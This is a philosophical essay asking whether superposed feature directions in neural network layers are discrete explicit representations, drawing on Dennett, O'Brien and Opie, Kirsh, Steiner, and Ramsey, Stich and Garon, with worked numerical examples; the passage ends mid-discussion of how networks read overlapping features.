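# Are superposed features in neural networks discrete explicit representations?

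## What makes a representation an explicit token?

An artificial neural network turns inputs into outputs by passing numbers through layers of simple units. The networks behind today's language models respond to a text in ways that depend on its subject, language, grammar and other properties, and researchers describe the networks as representing these properties. Many philosophers of mind say that a system represents something explicitly only if it contains a distinct physical item that stands for that thing, roughly as a word on a page does. The item must be able to be present or absent, and some part of the system must be able to read it. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have disagreed since the 1980s about whether the states of neural networks contain such items. Researchers have since learned to pick out large numbers of properties within one network state, which gives the debate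 new evidence to consider.

When a language model processes a French sentence about a bridge that collapsed, the state of a layer is a single list of numbers, yet researchers may report that this list represents "bridge", "French" and "past tense" at once. Does the layer then contain three representations, or one representation with complex content?

### Reading a property from a list of numbers

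Each unit in a layer holds one number, its activation level. Each connection from one unit to another has a weight, which multiplies the number passing along it. The receiving unit adds up its inputs and computes its own activation level from the total. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activation levels change with each input. The list of activation levels across a layer at one moment is the layer's activation vector. A layer with four units has a vector with four entries, which one can picture as an arrow in four-dimensional space. Layers in large language models have thousands of units.

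A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of proportions among the units. To find out how far an activation vector extends along a direction, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This sum is the dot product. Here is an invented layer of four units, with four directions and one activation vector:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bridge" direction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
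| "French" direction | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| "past tense" direction | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "question" direction | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| activation vector | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The dot product of the activation vector with the "bridge" direction is 3 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 6. The same procedure gives 4 for "French", 2 for "past tense" and 0 for "question". The vector is the sum of 6 times the "bridge" direction, 4 times the "French" direction and 2 times the "past tense" direction. An outside observer can do this arithmetic, and so can the network. A unit in the next layer with incoming weights of 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 receives a total input of 4, the value for "French".

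Removing only "French" changes the activation vector to 4, 4, 2, 2. All four units change, but the readings for "bridge" and "past tense" are still 6 and 2. "French" was therefore spread across all four units, none of which was dedicated to it. The original state contains three items if we count readings, but the layer has no separate part for any of them.

A feature is a property that a network represents along one direction, called its feature direction. The invented layer's feature directions are exactly at right angles, but real networks seem to represent more features than a layer has units by using directions that overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition.

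This section uses "token" in the philosophical sense, to mean a particular physical occurrence of a general kind, or type. The word "letter" contains six letter tokens but only four types, since "t" and "e" each occur twice. A network may have a direction for "French" for as long as its weights last, but a token of "French" would have to occur in a layer while the model processes a French sentence and be absent while it processes a German one.

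### Dennett's four styles of representation

Much of the discussion goes back to a 1982 taxonomy by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. O'Brien and Opie (1999), in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, explain it using the example of a Turing machine, an abstract computer. The machine has a tape divided into squares, each with room for a symbol, and a head that reads, writes and moves along the tape according to a fixed table of instructions.

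On Dennett's definition, a system represents information explicitly when it meets three conditions. A physically structured object must actually exist at the functionally relevant place in the system. The object must be a formula, a string or some other tokening of elements that have an interpretation. The system must also have a mechanism for reading or parsing it. Symbols on a Turing machine's tape meet all three conditions because they are physical marks, they have an interpretation, and the machine's head reads them.

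Suppose the tape encodes two sentences, "Every bridge in the city is closed" and "The Pont Neuf is a bridge in the city". It follows that the Pont Neuf is closed, though that sentence is not on the tape. Dennett calls information implicit when it is logically implied by what is explicit. O'Brien and Opie think this notion has no use in cognitive science, because a logical consequence has no effects until something derives it. If the machine can draw the conclusion and write it down, the information is potentially explicit. O'Brien and Opie use this term a little more broadly than Dennett, for anything the system can write given what is now on the tape, whether or not it strictly follows.

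The last of the four styles is tacit representation. The head behaves as if it followed instructions, but these need not be written on any tape because they are built into the head's structure. Some of them can be moved to the tape, as in a stored-program computer. They cannot all be moved, since something has to carry out the written instructions without first consulting further written instructions. Dennett credits the point to Gilbert Ryle, who argued that explicit reasoning depends on know-how that cannot itself consist of explicit rules, because that would lead to an infinite regress.

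Dennett's definition of explicit representation requires a structured object in the right place and a mechanism that can read it. It doesn't specify whether two such objects can share parts or whether one object can carry two pieces of information.

### One object, one meaning

O'Brien and Opie fill both gaps. They want a theory of consciousness in which conscious experience is identical to the explicit representation of information in the brain's neural networks, so they need a sharp line between what is explicit and what is not. They describe Dennett's explicit representations as "physically distinct objects, each possessed of a single semantic value". An object's semantic value is what it stands for, so each item of information has its own physical object.

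They then apply the taxonomy to networks, and count a stable pattern of activation that a network has settled into as an explicit representation. The pattern is physically discrete and has a complex structure, and other networks "read" it in that its effects on them depend on its exact profile. It also has only one meaning, since "no activation pattern ever represents more than one distinct content". What the weights store is only potentially explicit, because every weight contributes to every pattern the network can produce, so no weight or group of weights holds only one item of knowledge.

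Unlike anything in a Turing machine, a network's weights both store the information the network could make explicit and govern how it responds to every input. Potentially explicit information in a Turing machine is idle until the head writes it on the tape, but in a network it is always in use, so the distinction between potentially explicit and tacit information disappears.

On this account, the invented layer contains one token, the whole pattern 6, 2, 4, 0. The token has whatever single content belongs to that location in the space of possible patterns. "French" could be an aspect of this content, but it would have no separate token.

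Two philosophers criticized this definition in commentaries published with the article. Clapin (1999), in *What, exactly, is explicitness?*, first objects that Dennett never required a single semantic value. Written language may be the model case of explicit representation, but Dennett expressly allowed for systems that read maps or interpret diagrams. According to Clapin, Robert Cummins and Zenon Pylyshyn, whom O'Brien and Opie also cite in support, don't assume a single semantic value either.

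Without the added requirement, the line between activation and weights becomes less clear. Clapin argues that the weights of a network satisfy Dennett's definition as it stands. They form a physically structured object located where it matters, between input and output. They are one of many possible settings in a system that has an interpretation, and activity at the input units reads them. The weights store everything on top of everything else, but so does a recording of an orchestra. Every stretch of the groove in a vinyl record carries the violins and the horns together, yet Clapin expects most people to agree that the record represents the music explicitly.

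His other example, which bears directly on the bridge sentence, is a three-layer network whose input units fall into two groups, so that it can receive two inputs at once, one per group. The middle layer takes in both, and its activation pattern represents both at once over the same units. An activation pattern can therefore have more than one content.

O'Brien and Opie describe the meaning of patterns as a systematic mapping from locations in activation space to things in the represented domain. Since a pattern has exactly one location, one could reply that the middle layer represents a single compound state of affairs, this input together with that one. This reply is consistent, but it makes the single-value requirement trivial to meet, because any state has a single content if one may join all its contents with "and". A page of text would also count as a single token, although people count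 its words as separate tokens. For the requirement to rule anything out, there has to be some reason to treat a compound content as a unit, apart from the wish for a count of one.

In another comment, Jennifer Church asks what "physically discrete object" means. Church asks whether the neurons that encode an item must encode only that item, whether they must be adjacent, and whether a unique firing pattern counts as a discrete object. Church also cannot see why information stored as a mere disposition should lack a discrete object, since unconscious knowledge also consists in particular states of particular neurons. If the stable pattern is what matters, Church suspects that its discreteness adds nothing to its stability.

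O'Brien and Opie settle some of this. A pattern of firing can be an explicit token, since they call the pattern itself a complex physical object. It need not have neurons to itself, because one network produces many patterns with the same units at different times. It must be stable because, before the network settles, activation levels change too fast for there to be any one determinate pattern to interpret. So the discreteness they have in mind is largely discreteness in time, with a given network carrying one pattern and then another. This answers Church in part, but it doesn't address two contents that occupy the same units at the same moment. Axel Cleeremans and Luis Jiménez, who also commented on the article, doubt the stability requirement. In many network models, one module begins to process its input before that input has settled, so unstable patterns have effects too. They also complain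 that O'Brien and Opie never specify how static a pattern must be.

O'Brien and Opie add a further restriction, which is that a digital simulation of a network does not contain activation patterns at all. The computer holds an array of symbols that describe the activation level of each unit, and they regard this array as no more an activation pattern than a simulated hurricane is a hurricane. Language models run as such arrays on digital chips. If the restriction holds, the chip contains explicit tokens of the numbers 6, 2, 4 and 0 but no token of anything that their pattern stands for.

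This seems too hasty here. The hurricane comparison belongs to an argument about consciousness, where the pattern's physical make-up is supposed to matter for its own sake, and Cleeremans and Jiménez find the claim unsupported even there. Dennett's definition requires a physically structured object with an interpretation and a reader. The stored numbers are physical states of the chip, and the next layer's arithmetic operates on them and gives different results if they change. An object made of stored numbers is therefore at least a candidate for an explicit token, whether or not it could support experience.

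### Explicitness as ease of use

A different tradition considers the reader first and the object being read second. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, thinks that the written word has misled people about explicitness. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, lists the four properties of words that Kirsh has in mind: a word has a definite location, it can move to another context and keep its meaning, its meaning is determinate, and that meaning is directly available to anyone who knows the language, without translation. Kirsh warns against ascribing all of these properties to representations in the head, and holds that explicitness has "more to do with what is present in a process sense" than with structure.

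Kirsh proposes measuring explicitness by how quickly a system can get at information and use it. His standard is constant time, meaning a time that does not grow with the size of what the system has to read. For example, the last digit of a binary numeral shows whether the number is even, however long the numeral is. A base-three numeral also determines whether the number is even, but one has to add up all its digits to find out, which takes longer for longer numerals. By Kirsh's standard, then, only the binary numeral makes this information explicit.

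Kirsh keeps some structural requirements, but replaces the four properties of words with four conditions, which Steiner lists. First, the vehicles of information, the physical items that carry it, must be easy to separate from one another. Second, it must be trivial to identify a symbol and its meaning. Third, symbols must be readable in constant time and fall within the attention span of whatever operates on them. Fourth, what a symbol explicitly encodes depends on the processes it sets off in constant time. Under the first condition, if a system has to do a lot of work to disentangle an item from its neighbours, the item was not explicit before that work.

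Under a strict constant-time standard, most English sentences would fail to represent explicitly what they state, because longer sentences take longer to parse. Yet those sentences were supposed to be the paradigm of explicit representation. The standard is more attractive if explicitness is a matter of degree. One dot product with an activation vector yields the reading for "French", and it takes the same number of steps whatever else the vector contains. The vector also determines whether an odd number of the three properties is present, but no single dot product yields that answer, even with a cut-off applied to the result. In the spirit of Kirsh's measure, the presence of "French" is therefore more explicit in the layer than whether the count is odd or even.

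Andy Clark went further and made explicitness entirely a matter of how easily a system can use the information and in how many different ways. Clapin agrees, and suggests that activation patterns differ from weights because other parts of the system can use activation patterns for many purposes, while the information in the weights is not very portable. If a system used the information in its weights more readily than its activation patterns, the weights would be the explicit part. So nobody can tell whether a state is explicit by looking at the state alone.

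Steiner calls this the procedural view and objects that it confuses what a system contains with what it has access to. A specialised module for early vision may work on definite internal representations that no other part of the mind can use, and it would be odd to call them inexplicit for that reason. Steiner also objects that the view fails to distinguish information a system is using now from information it could easily use.

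The second complaint seems decisive for networks. A language model can easily use its knowledge of French at any time. If easy use were enough, "French" would be explicit in the model even while it reads German, and a token of it would never be absent. Dennett's definition avoids this because it requires an object that actually exists in the relevant place. It also includes a role for the reader, which keeps what is right in the procedural view. On this understanding, an explicit representation is information carried by a token that is present in the system and that some mechanism there can read.

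Steiner's own definition still requires a distinct physical structure, but in a looser sense of "distinct". A system explicitly represents a content at a given time if it contains a distinct physical structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying that content. The structure need not have clean boundaries. Two such structures, or vehicles, may share some of their neurons, and a vehicle may even share all of its neurons, some with one neighbour and some with another. Steiner rules out total overlap, where two vehicles have exactly the same active parts, because then one could not tell them apart and neither would have a content of its own.

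In the invented layer, whether "bridge", "French" and "past tense" have separate vehicles depends on what counts as a vehicle. If a vehicle is a set of units, the three overlap totally and Steiner's rule excludes them. But the reason for the rule does not apply, since they can be distinguished with three dot products. There may be three vehicles on the same units if a vehicle can be a pattern of proportions over them. Steiner was thinking of sets of firing neurons and does not discuss that case.

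### Symbols that match physical structure

The most demanding account comes from the classical theory of mind, which holds that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rules, much as in a digital computer. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended this theory in 1988 against the connectionists, who proposed to model the mind with neural networks. In a passage that O'Brien and Opie quote, Fodor and Pylyshyn state that the symbol structures of a classical model "correspond to real physical structures in the brain". If a simple symbol is part of a complex one, as "bridge" is part of "the bridge collapsed", then some physical relation among brain states must also correspond to the relation of part to whole.

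Fodor and Pylyshyn also require that the physical properties corresponding to the structure of the symbols be the ones that cause the system to behave as it does. With enough ingenuity, one can map almost any set of symbols onto almost any complicated object. The causal condition rules out most such mappings, because the object's behaviour doesn't depend on the properties they pick out.

The classical theory does not strictly require discrete items that an inspector could see, although Steiner observes that people tend to read it that way. Fodor treats a symbol's form as a higher-order physical property, which may come down to shape in some cases, so discreteness could logically be purely functional, depending on what the item does rather than where its edges lie. Stephen Stich went further, holding that a brain state gets its syntactic properties from its causal relations to other states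 rather than from its intrinsic form. Yet classical theorists mostly write as if symbols had real physical counterparts with parts of their own, and neural networks look least like symbol systems on that version of the theory.

### Five demands on a distinct token

These authors use "distinct", "discrete" and "separable" for several things at once, and a network could satisfy some of them and fail others. The following list is not a standard one, but it separates five requirements that "physically distinct" may place on a token: having its own parts, having a single content, being separable, being individually manipulable, and being independent of the describer's choices.

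A token has its own parts if some portion of the system belongs to it and to no other token present at the time. Fodor and Pylyshyn come close to requiring this when they ask for physical counterparts to symbols and their constituents. O'Brien and Opie also suggest it when they write of one physically discrete object for each item of data, but they let the same units carry successive patterns, so the requirement covers only tokens present at the same time. Steiner lets tokens share some of their parts but not all of them. If parts are units, the invented layer does not meet the requirement at all.

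O'Brien and Opie add to Dennett's account the requirement that an explicit token have a single content. Steiner also requires this, but Clapin rejects it. This requirement is different from the requirement that a token have its own parts, though the two are easily confused. A token could have a region of the system to itself and still be ambiguous, like the word "bank" on an otherwise empty page.

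Separability requires that a token can be present or absent, and that the system can read it correctly, whatever other tokens are present. This is based on Kirsh's condition that vehicles be easy to separate. Kirsh emphasizes that reading them should take little effort, while the requirement here is stricter because it must hold for every combination of other tokens. Letters on a page are separable in this sense, because an "e" is legible next to any other letter. But if transparencies with one word each are stacked, a word may be legible under two others but not under twenty.

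Individual manipulability requires that one can add, remove or change a token while the others stay as they are. The head of a Turing machine does this whenever it erases one square. William Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon built a well-known argument on a related idea, functional discreteness, part of which is that a person can gain or lose a single belief. Kirsh's observation that words can move from one context to another suggests a similar requirement. Something can be individually readable without being individually manipulable. A listener can pick out the violins on a vinyl record, but no one can scrape them out of the groove with a blade and leave the horns.

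The last requirement is that the tokens exist independently of how we choose to describe the network. Fodor and Pylyshyn in effect require this when they say that the physical counterparts of symbols must cause the behaviour. Steiner disagrees, holding that we recognise a vehicle among all the firing neurons by the meaning we attribute to it. The invented layer gives a reason to worry that the tokens depend on our description. The vector 6, 2, 4, 0 is six parts "bridge", four parts "French" and two parts "past tense", but it is also six parts unit 1, two parts unit 2 and four parts unit 3, and it can be built from infinitely many other sets of four directions. Arithmetic gives no reason to prefer any of these sets. If there is a reason, it will be a fact about the network, such as which directions the weights of the next layer respond to.

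The list doesn't require a token to be spatially compact, although Church's question about adjacent neurons shows that this is a natural requirement to consider. A computer file can be a definite item without being stored in one place. When a disk has little free space left, the operating system splits a new file into blocks, puts them wherever there is room, and records their order in an index. Main memory divides data even more finely. On a common type of memory module, eight chips each hold eight of the sixty-four bits that the processor fetches together. The scattered file is still a definite item because a user can open, copy, alter or delete it without changing other files. Steiner likewise allows that the vehicle of a complex content in the brain may be split between regions. But the scattered file still has parts of its own, since each block holds data from that file only, whereas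 each unit in the four-unit layer contributes to "bridge", "French" and "past tense" at the same time, so no unit belongs to only one of them.

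## Why were distributed networks thought to have no discrete tokens?

If every unit and weight in a network contributes to many items of information at once, the network may seem to contain no separate items at all. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) used this idea to argue that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, then there are no beliefs, just as there are no witches and no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning materials gave off.

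Ramsey and colleagues defended only this conditional claim and took no position on whether human memory works that way. Anyone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can accept the conditional and conclude that such networks are bad models of the mind. Ramsey and colleagues therefore expected Fodor and Pylyshyn, as critics of connectionism, to welcome the argument.

### Gaining and losing one belief

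People ordinarily explain one another's behaviour by citing beliefs and desires, a practice philosophers call folk psychology. Ramsey and colleagues hold that folk psychology presupposes propositional modularity, the thesis that beliefs and desires are functionally discrete, have meaning, and cause behaviour and other mental states. A belief's content is a proposition, which is what a declarative sentence states.

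They use two stories to explain functional discreteness. In one, Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but has forgotten nothing else. This story makes sense to us, so we must think of beliefs as things a person can gain or lose one at a time. A belief may still depend on others, since nobody could come to believe that the keys are in the refrigerator without knowing about cars and refrigerators. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, adds that someone who forgets having unplugged the phone also forgets having unplugged something. Beliefs may therefore come and go in small clusters, but the main idea still holds because everything outside the cluster stays as it was.

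In the other story, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief would be enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. According to folk psychology, there is a fact about whether he used the belief about the hotel, the belief about the train, or both. So a belief must be able to have an effect on one occasion and none on another, even when it is relevant both times.

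Older models of memory fit both stories. In a semantic network, for example, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one node and leave the others alone. A modeller can also check which nodes a search activated, and a search may end without reaching "cats have paws".

### Sixteen propositions in 73 numbers

The argument applies to networks that meet three conditions. They store information across their weights, so one cannot say where any particular proposition is stored. Their hidden units, which lie between input and output, have no obvious individual meaning. And their designers offer them as models of thinking that compete with symbolic models, not as models of how the brain carries out a symbolic program.

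Ramsey and colleagues call such networks subsymbolic, a term they take from Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). Smolensky thought that the numerical variables in these networks stand for features more fine-grained than the concepts people consciously use. A network without tokens for whole propositions might therefore still have tokens for something smaller.

To illustrate their case, Ramsey and colleagues trained a network, Network A, to classify sixteen simple propositions about dogs, cats and fish as true or false. It has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The first eight input units encode the proposition's subject, and the other eight encode its predicate. "Dogs" is 11000011 and "have fur" is 00001111, where 1 marks an active unit. They used backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output, and stopped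 when the output was above 0.9 for each of the ten true propositions and below 0.1 for each of the six false ones.

The trained network has 68 weights and five biases, which are constants added to the inputs of the hidden and output units. These 73 numbers store the information that dogs have fur, since the network gives the right answer for that proposition. But every answer depends on many of them, and each helps encode many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a role in a given computation.

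They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen propositions plus one more, "Fish have eggs". A semantic network would need one extra, easily identified node for this. Networks A and B differ in many places, but none of the differences can be identified as the added proposition.

Folk psychology treats the people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural kind, about which one can state general laws. Networks A and B both store this information, as would any number of other networks with different weights. Ramsey and colleagues use the comparison to argue also that these networks have nothing in common that connectionist theory can describe and that would support general laws. Smolensky contested this part of the argument in 1995. The claim is open to some doubt, at least for networks without hidden units. Such a network answers "true" to "Dogs have fur" when the dot product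 of its weights with the input code, plus a bias, is above a certain threshold, so all the networks that give this answer share that property. But Ramsey and colleagues could reply that this only restates how the networks respond and does not identify an inner state that makes them respond that way.

The comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because separately trained networks can end up with very different weights even if they learn the same things. A better test of whether a network can gain one proposition would be to start from Network A and look for the smallest change that adds "Fish have eggs" without altering its other answers.

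The input codes raise a further problem, because they contain a pattern that makes the task easy:

| Predicate | Code | Active units | True of |
|---|---|---|---|
| have fur | 00001111 | 4 | dogs, cats |
| have paws | 00110011 | 4 | dogs, cats |
| have fleas | 00111111 | 6 | dogs, cats |
| have legs | 00111100 | 4 | dogs, cats |
| have scales | 00110000 | 2 | fish |
| have fins | 00001100 | 2 | fish |
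| have gills | 00000011 | 2 | fish |
| have eggs (Network B only) | 11001000 | 3 | fish |

Every predicate true of dogs and cats has at least four active units, and every predicate true of fish has at most three. A network could get all seventeen propositions right by checking whether the subject is a fish and whether the predicate has at least four active units. The same rule works for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which Network A also got right without having seen them in training. Network A may have learned something less tidy. But if a general rule is enough for the task, the lack of a separate part for each proposition isn't surprising and has little to do with distributed storage. Henry couldn't use such a rule to work out where the car keys are, so a network that stores many unrelated facts would be a better test case.

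### Three places to look for the missing tokens

Ramsey and colleagues answer three versions of the objection that their networks do store propositions discretely, though not obviously.

One version appeals to a hidden code. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who understood the system well enough could erase that sentence alone. A network's weights might also contain a discrete code that casual inspection doesn't reveal. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out, and that discovering such a code would seriously undermine their argument. But they think the critic must show that the code is likely to exist.

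This was a reasonable reply in 1990, but it makes their conclusion depend on what later methods of analysis find. In *Not The Mind's New Science?* (1993), Van Gelder imagined a connectionist who insists that the latest "high-powered gadgetron analysis techniques" reveal aspects of a network that correspond to beliefs. He thought Ramsey and colleagues had apparently rebutted this argument. The feature directions researchers now recover from language models are candidates for a hidden code, though a direction for "French" is not by itself a token of a proposition.

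In another version of the objection, some critics looked for beliefs in the activation of the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values define a point in a four-dimensional space, and every proposition has its own point. The critics proposed that this point is the network's encoding of the proposition.

Ramsey and colleagues reject the view that beliefs are activation patterns for two reasons. First, beliefs last longer than activation patterns do. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even if you haven't thought about it until now, whereas an activation pattern exists only while the network has the relevant input. Second, people have an enormous number of beliefs at once, but a network has at most one activation pattern at a time.

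Activation patterns are short-lived, which is a good reason not to identify them with stored beliefs. They can still count as explicit representations, because a token need not last long. A word shown on a screen for half a second is still a token of that word. The objection from duration also depends partly on the choice of network. Network A is feed-forward, so activity passes through it once, from input to output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism includes the objection that such networks are too weak to explain even short-term memory. In a network with loops, activity can outlast the input that caused it.

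Some critics suggested that beliefs are dispositions to produce the patterns, rather than the patterns themselves. A sugar cube is soluble even when it is dry, and Network A is likewise disposed to produce the pattern for "Dogs have fur" even while it processes something else. These dispositions last, but Ramsey and colleagues reply that they cannot act separately. If Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train are two dispositions of one network, and both depend on the same weights, there is no obvious sense in which one contributed to a particular inference while the other did not.

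### Do contents that share weights have to act together?

Ramsey and colleagues conclude that the representation of a particular proposition cannot plausibly play a causal role in a network, because the network has no discrete parts representing individual propositions. Egan objects that this follows only if a representation must be a discrete part to be a cause. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists say that this gene causes the disease, even though biochemists may have no reason to treat the gene's complicated chemical structure as a single thing. Similarly, a belief could have definite effects even if its physical basis were not a unit in the theory of networks.

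Van Gelder instead accepts that these networks contain nothing that corresponds to a belief. He concludes that beliefs are some function of how a person behaves and were never inner items. Friedman and Duede (2026) extend this line of thought to language models in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They argue that methods which match feature directions to beliefs or desires are too fragile, and that researchers should start from behaviour. Stich also came to doubt that such networks rule out beliefs. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, he suspects that the claim "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false, because nothing settles how wrong a theory must be before its terms refer to nothing.

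These replies may defend the existence of beliefs, but they don't show that the network has discrete tokens. Van Gelder concedes that there are none of the relevant kind, and Egan argues that beliefs could exist without them.

In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) address discreteness more directly. They identify the assumption that when the units and connections encoding one representation are causally active, every other representation they encode is causally active too. O'Brien and Opie accept something very similar when they describe all the information in a network's weights as causally active whenever the network responds to an input. Forster and Saidel offer a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which a single representation can be added or deleted. Defenders of the original argument replied that the model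 has some causally discrete features and some distributed ones, but none that are truly both.

A smaller invented example shows that the assumption is false as a general principle. Suppose that one unit stands for "the butler is lying" and receives input from four others. The pattern 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 over the four units stands for "the train is out of service", and the pattern 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 stands for "the hotel is closed". The network has learned to infer the lie from either pattern, and it stores both links in the same four weights:

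| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| link from the train | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| link from the hotel | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| actual weights (sum) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Each weight belongs to both links. When the train pattern occurs, the unit receives 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6, of which the link from the hotel contributes 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If we delete the link from the hotel, the weights become 3, 3, 3, 3, and the unit still receives 6 from the train pattern but now receives 0 from the hotel pattern. So even when two contents share all their weights, one can contribute to the unit's input while the other contributes nothing, and we can remove one without affecting the other.

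Ramsey and colleagues could object that the hotel's share of each weight does pass something on, and that these amounts only cancel out. They would be right, but removing all these shares together would not change the response to the train pattern, which seems enough to call the link idle.

The example works because the two input patterns are at right angles. In Network A, "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" each activate eight input units and share six of them, so their patterns are not at right angles, and links that respond to them would affect each other. Network A's hidden units also don't simply add up their inputs and pass on the total, so there may be no clean way to divide its weights into one share for each proposition. Whether contents that share weights can act separately therefore depends on the network and on how much its patterns overlap.

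Clark offered a test that doesn't require dividing up the weights. As Stich reports it, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. If someone sees a car crash and dials 999, the belief that there was a crash caused the call because the person would not have called without it. The belief that cats have fur was not a cause, since the person would have called anyway.

Stich replies with the example of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau used his belief about the train and gave no thought to the hotel. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. Clark's test then gives the wrong result, because the belief about the train caused the conclusion even though the conclusion did not depend on it. Stich's reply seems right about this case, since we need to know which of two available lines of reasoning Clouseau used, and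 Clark's test shows only what the conclusion depends on.

In the four-unit example, if Clouseau thinks only of the train, the four units have activations of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and the output unit receives 6. If he thinks only of the hotel, the output unit receives 2. If he thinks of both and the patterns add together, the four units have activations of 1, 0, 1, 0 and the output unit receives 8. The three possibilities in the original story then correspond to three different states of the network, but only if a single activation pattern can represent two contents at once.

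### One pattern, one content

In reply to the activation-pattern proposal, Ramsey and colleagues argue that a network has at most one activation pattern at a time, while a person has many beliefs at once. This rules out identifying beliefs with patterns. It rules out several representations being present in one pattern only if each pattern has just one content, which the reply takes for granted. The critics who made the proposal shared this assumption, since they proposed to match each proposition with one whole pattern.

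O'Brien and Opie openly assume that each activation pattern has a single content, and their division between weights and activation depends on this assumption. They deny that weights store information explicitly because the storage is superpositional, with many contents in the same weights. If activation patterns also hold several contents in the same units, O'Brien and Opie would have to say that such patterns are no more explicit than weights, or else find another reason for denying that weights are explicit.

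At the time, a well-developed theory already held that activation patterns carry several contents at once. Van Gelder's *Distributed Representation* (1989) defines distribution as the superposition of contents, which means that the same resources represent several contents. A single point in the space of possible representations then stands for many contents simultaneously. A file scattered over a disk is not distributed in this sense, even though it is spread over many parts, because no other file uses its blocks. The textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations* quotes van Gelder's later judgement that this definition excludes very many kinds of representation but still covers virtually all the standard examples of distribution.

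The definition applies to activation as well as weights. *Distributed vs. local representation* mentions both using one distributed pattern to represent several items and using one set of weights to store many associations between inputs and outputs. Van Gelder argued in 1989 that distributed schemes are essentially incompatible with symbolic ones, and did not conclude that networks contain many discrete tokens. A pattern that represents several items may therefore contain several tokens, or counting tokens may be the wrong way to describe it.

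Even Network A gives some reason to doubt that each of its patterns has only one content. Because separate input units encode the subject and the predicate, the total input to each hidden unit is the sum of a contribution from the subject, a contribution from the predicate and a bias. "Dogs" makes the same contribution to each hidden unit in "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws". We can't infer that the pattern 21, 75, 73, 12 contains readable tokens of "dogs" and "fur", since each hidden unit transforms its total before passing it on, and the only unit that receives the results uses them to answer "true" or "false". But we also can't infer that the pattern has only one content because it is a single pattern.

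Research on language models has made the assumption much harder to accept. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how a layer can store more features than it has neurons (units). Only a few of these features are relevant to any given input, but together they activate many more neurons, so it is effectively impossible to match particular neurons with particular features. On this account, a layer's activation vector normally carries several features at once.

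"Superposition" has a narrower meaning in this research than it had for van Gelder. A discussion in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication on the inner workings of neural networks, distinguishes two ideas within the older notion of distributed representation, composition and superposition. With composition, a network can represent a French sentence about a bridge by combining a direction for "French" with a direction for "bridge", and it needs no more directions than the layer has units. The four directions of the invented layer that represented "bridge", "French" and "past tense" are superposed in van Gelder's sense because they use the same units, but not in the narrower sense. Four directions fit at right angles in four dimensions, so each reading is exact whatever else is present. With a fifth feature direction, at least two of the five would not be at right angles to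 each other, and the presence of one feature could change the reading for another.

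## How can a network hold more features than it has dimensions?

How much a fifth feature direction disturbs the readings in a four-unit layer depends on how the network reads its features and how many are active at once.

### Sharing units and sharing dimensions

A layer with two units might represent "bridge" on unit 1 and "French" on unit 2. The feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and we can read each feature from a single unit. If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both units now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the dot product with each direction still gives that feature's value exactly. The four-unit layer that held "bridge", "French" and "past tense" is a larger example of this.

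Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this rotation to distinguish polysemanticity from superposition, which are easy to confuse. A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. Rotation can change whether units are polysemantic because it changes how the feature directions line up with the units. It doesn't affect superposition, which depends on the overlaps between the directions. So a unit that responds to both bridges and French doesn't prove that the layer has more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues also describe experiments in which several features ended up on one unit because of the random starting weights, even though the layer had enough dimensions for each feature to have its own.

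If the two-unit layer must also represent "past tense", it has three features in two dimensions, and they can't all be at right angles to one another. Only this last case is superposition in the narrow sense, as opposed to van Gelder's wider one.

### Overlap alone does not spoil a reading

Suppose the direction for "French" is (1, 0) and the direction for "bridge" is (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6, so a reader that uses the "French" direction as its weights will output 0.6 when only "bridge" is present at strength 1. Such false readings are called interference.

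But the network doesn't have to read a feature along the feature's own direction. A unit with weights (1, −0.75) receives 1 from "French" and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 from "bridge". Another unit with weights (0, 1.25) receives 0 from "French" and 1 from "bridge". Together, the two units recover the exact amount of each feature in any mixture of the two, even though the feature directions overlap heavily.

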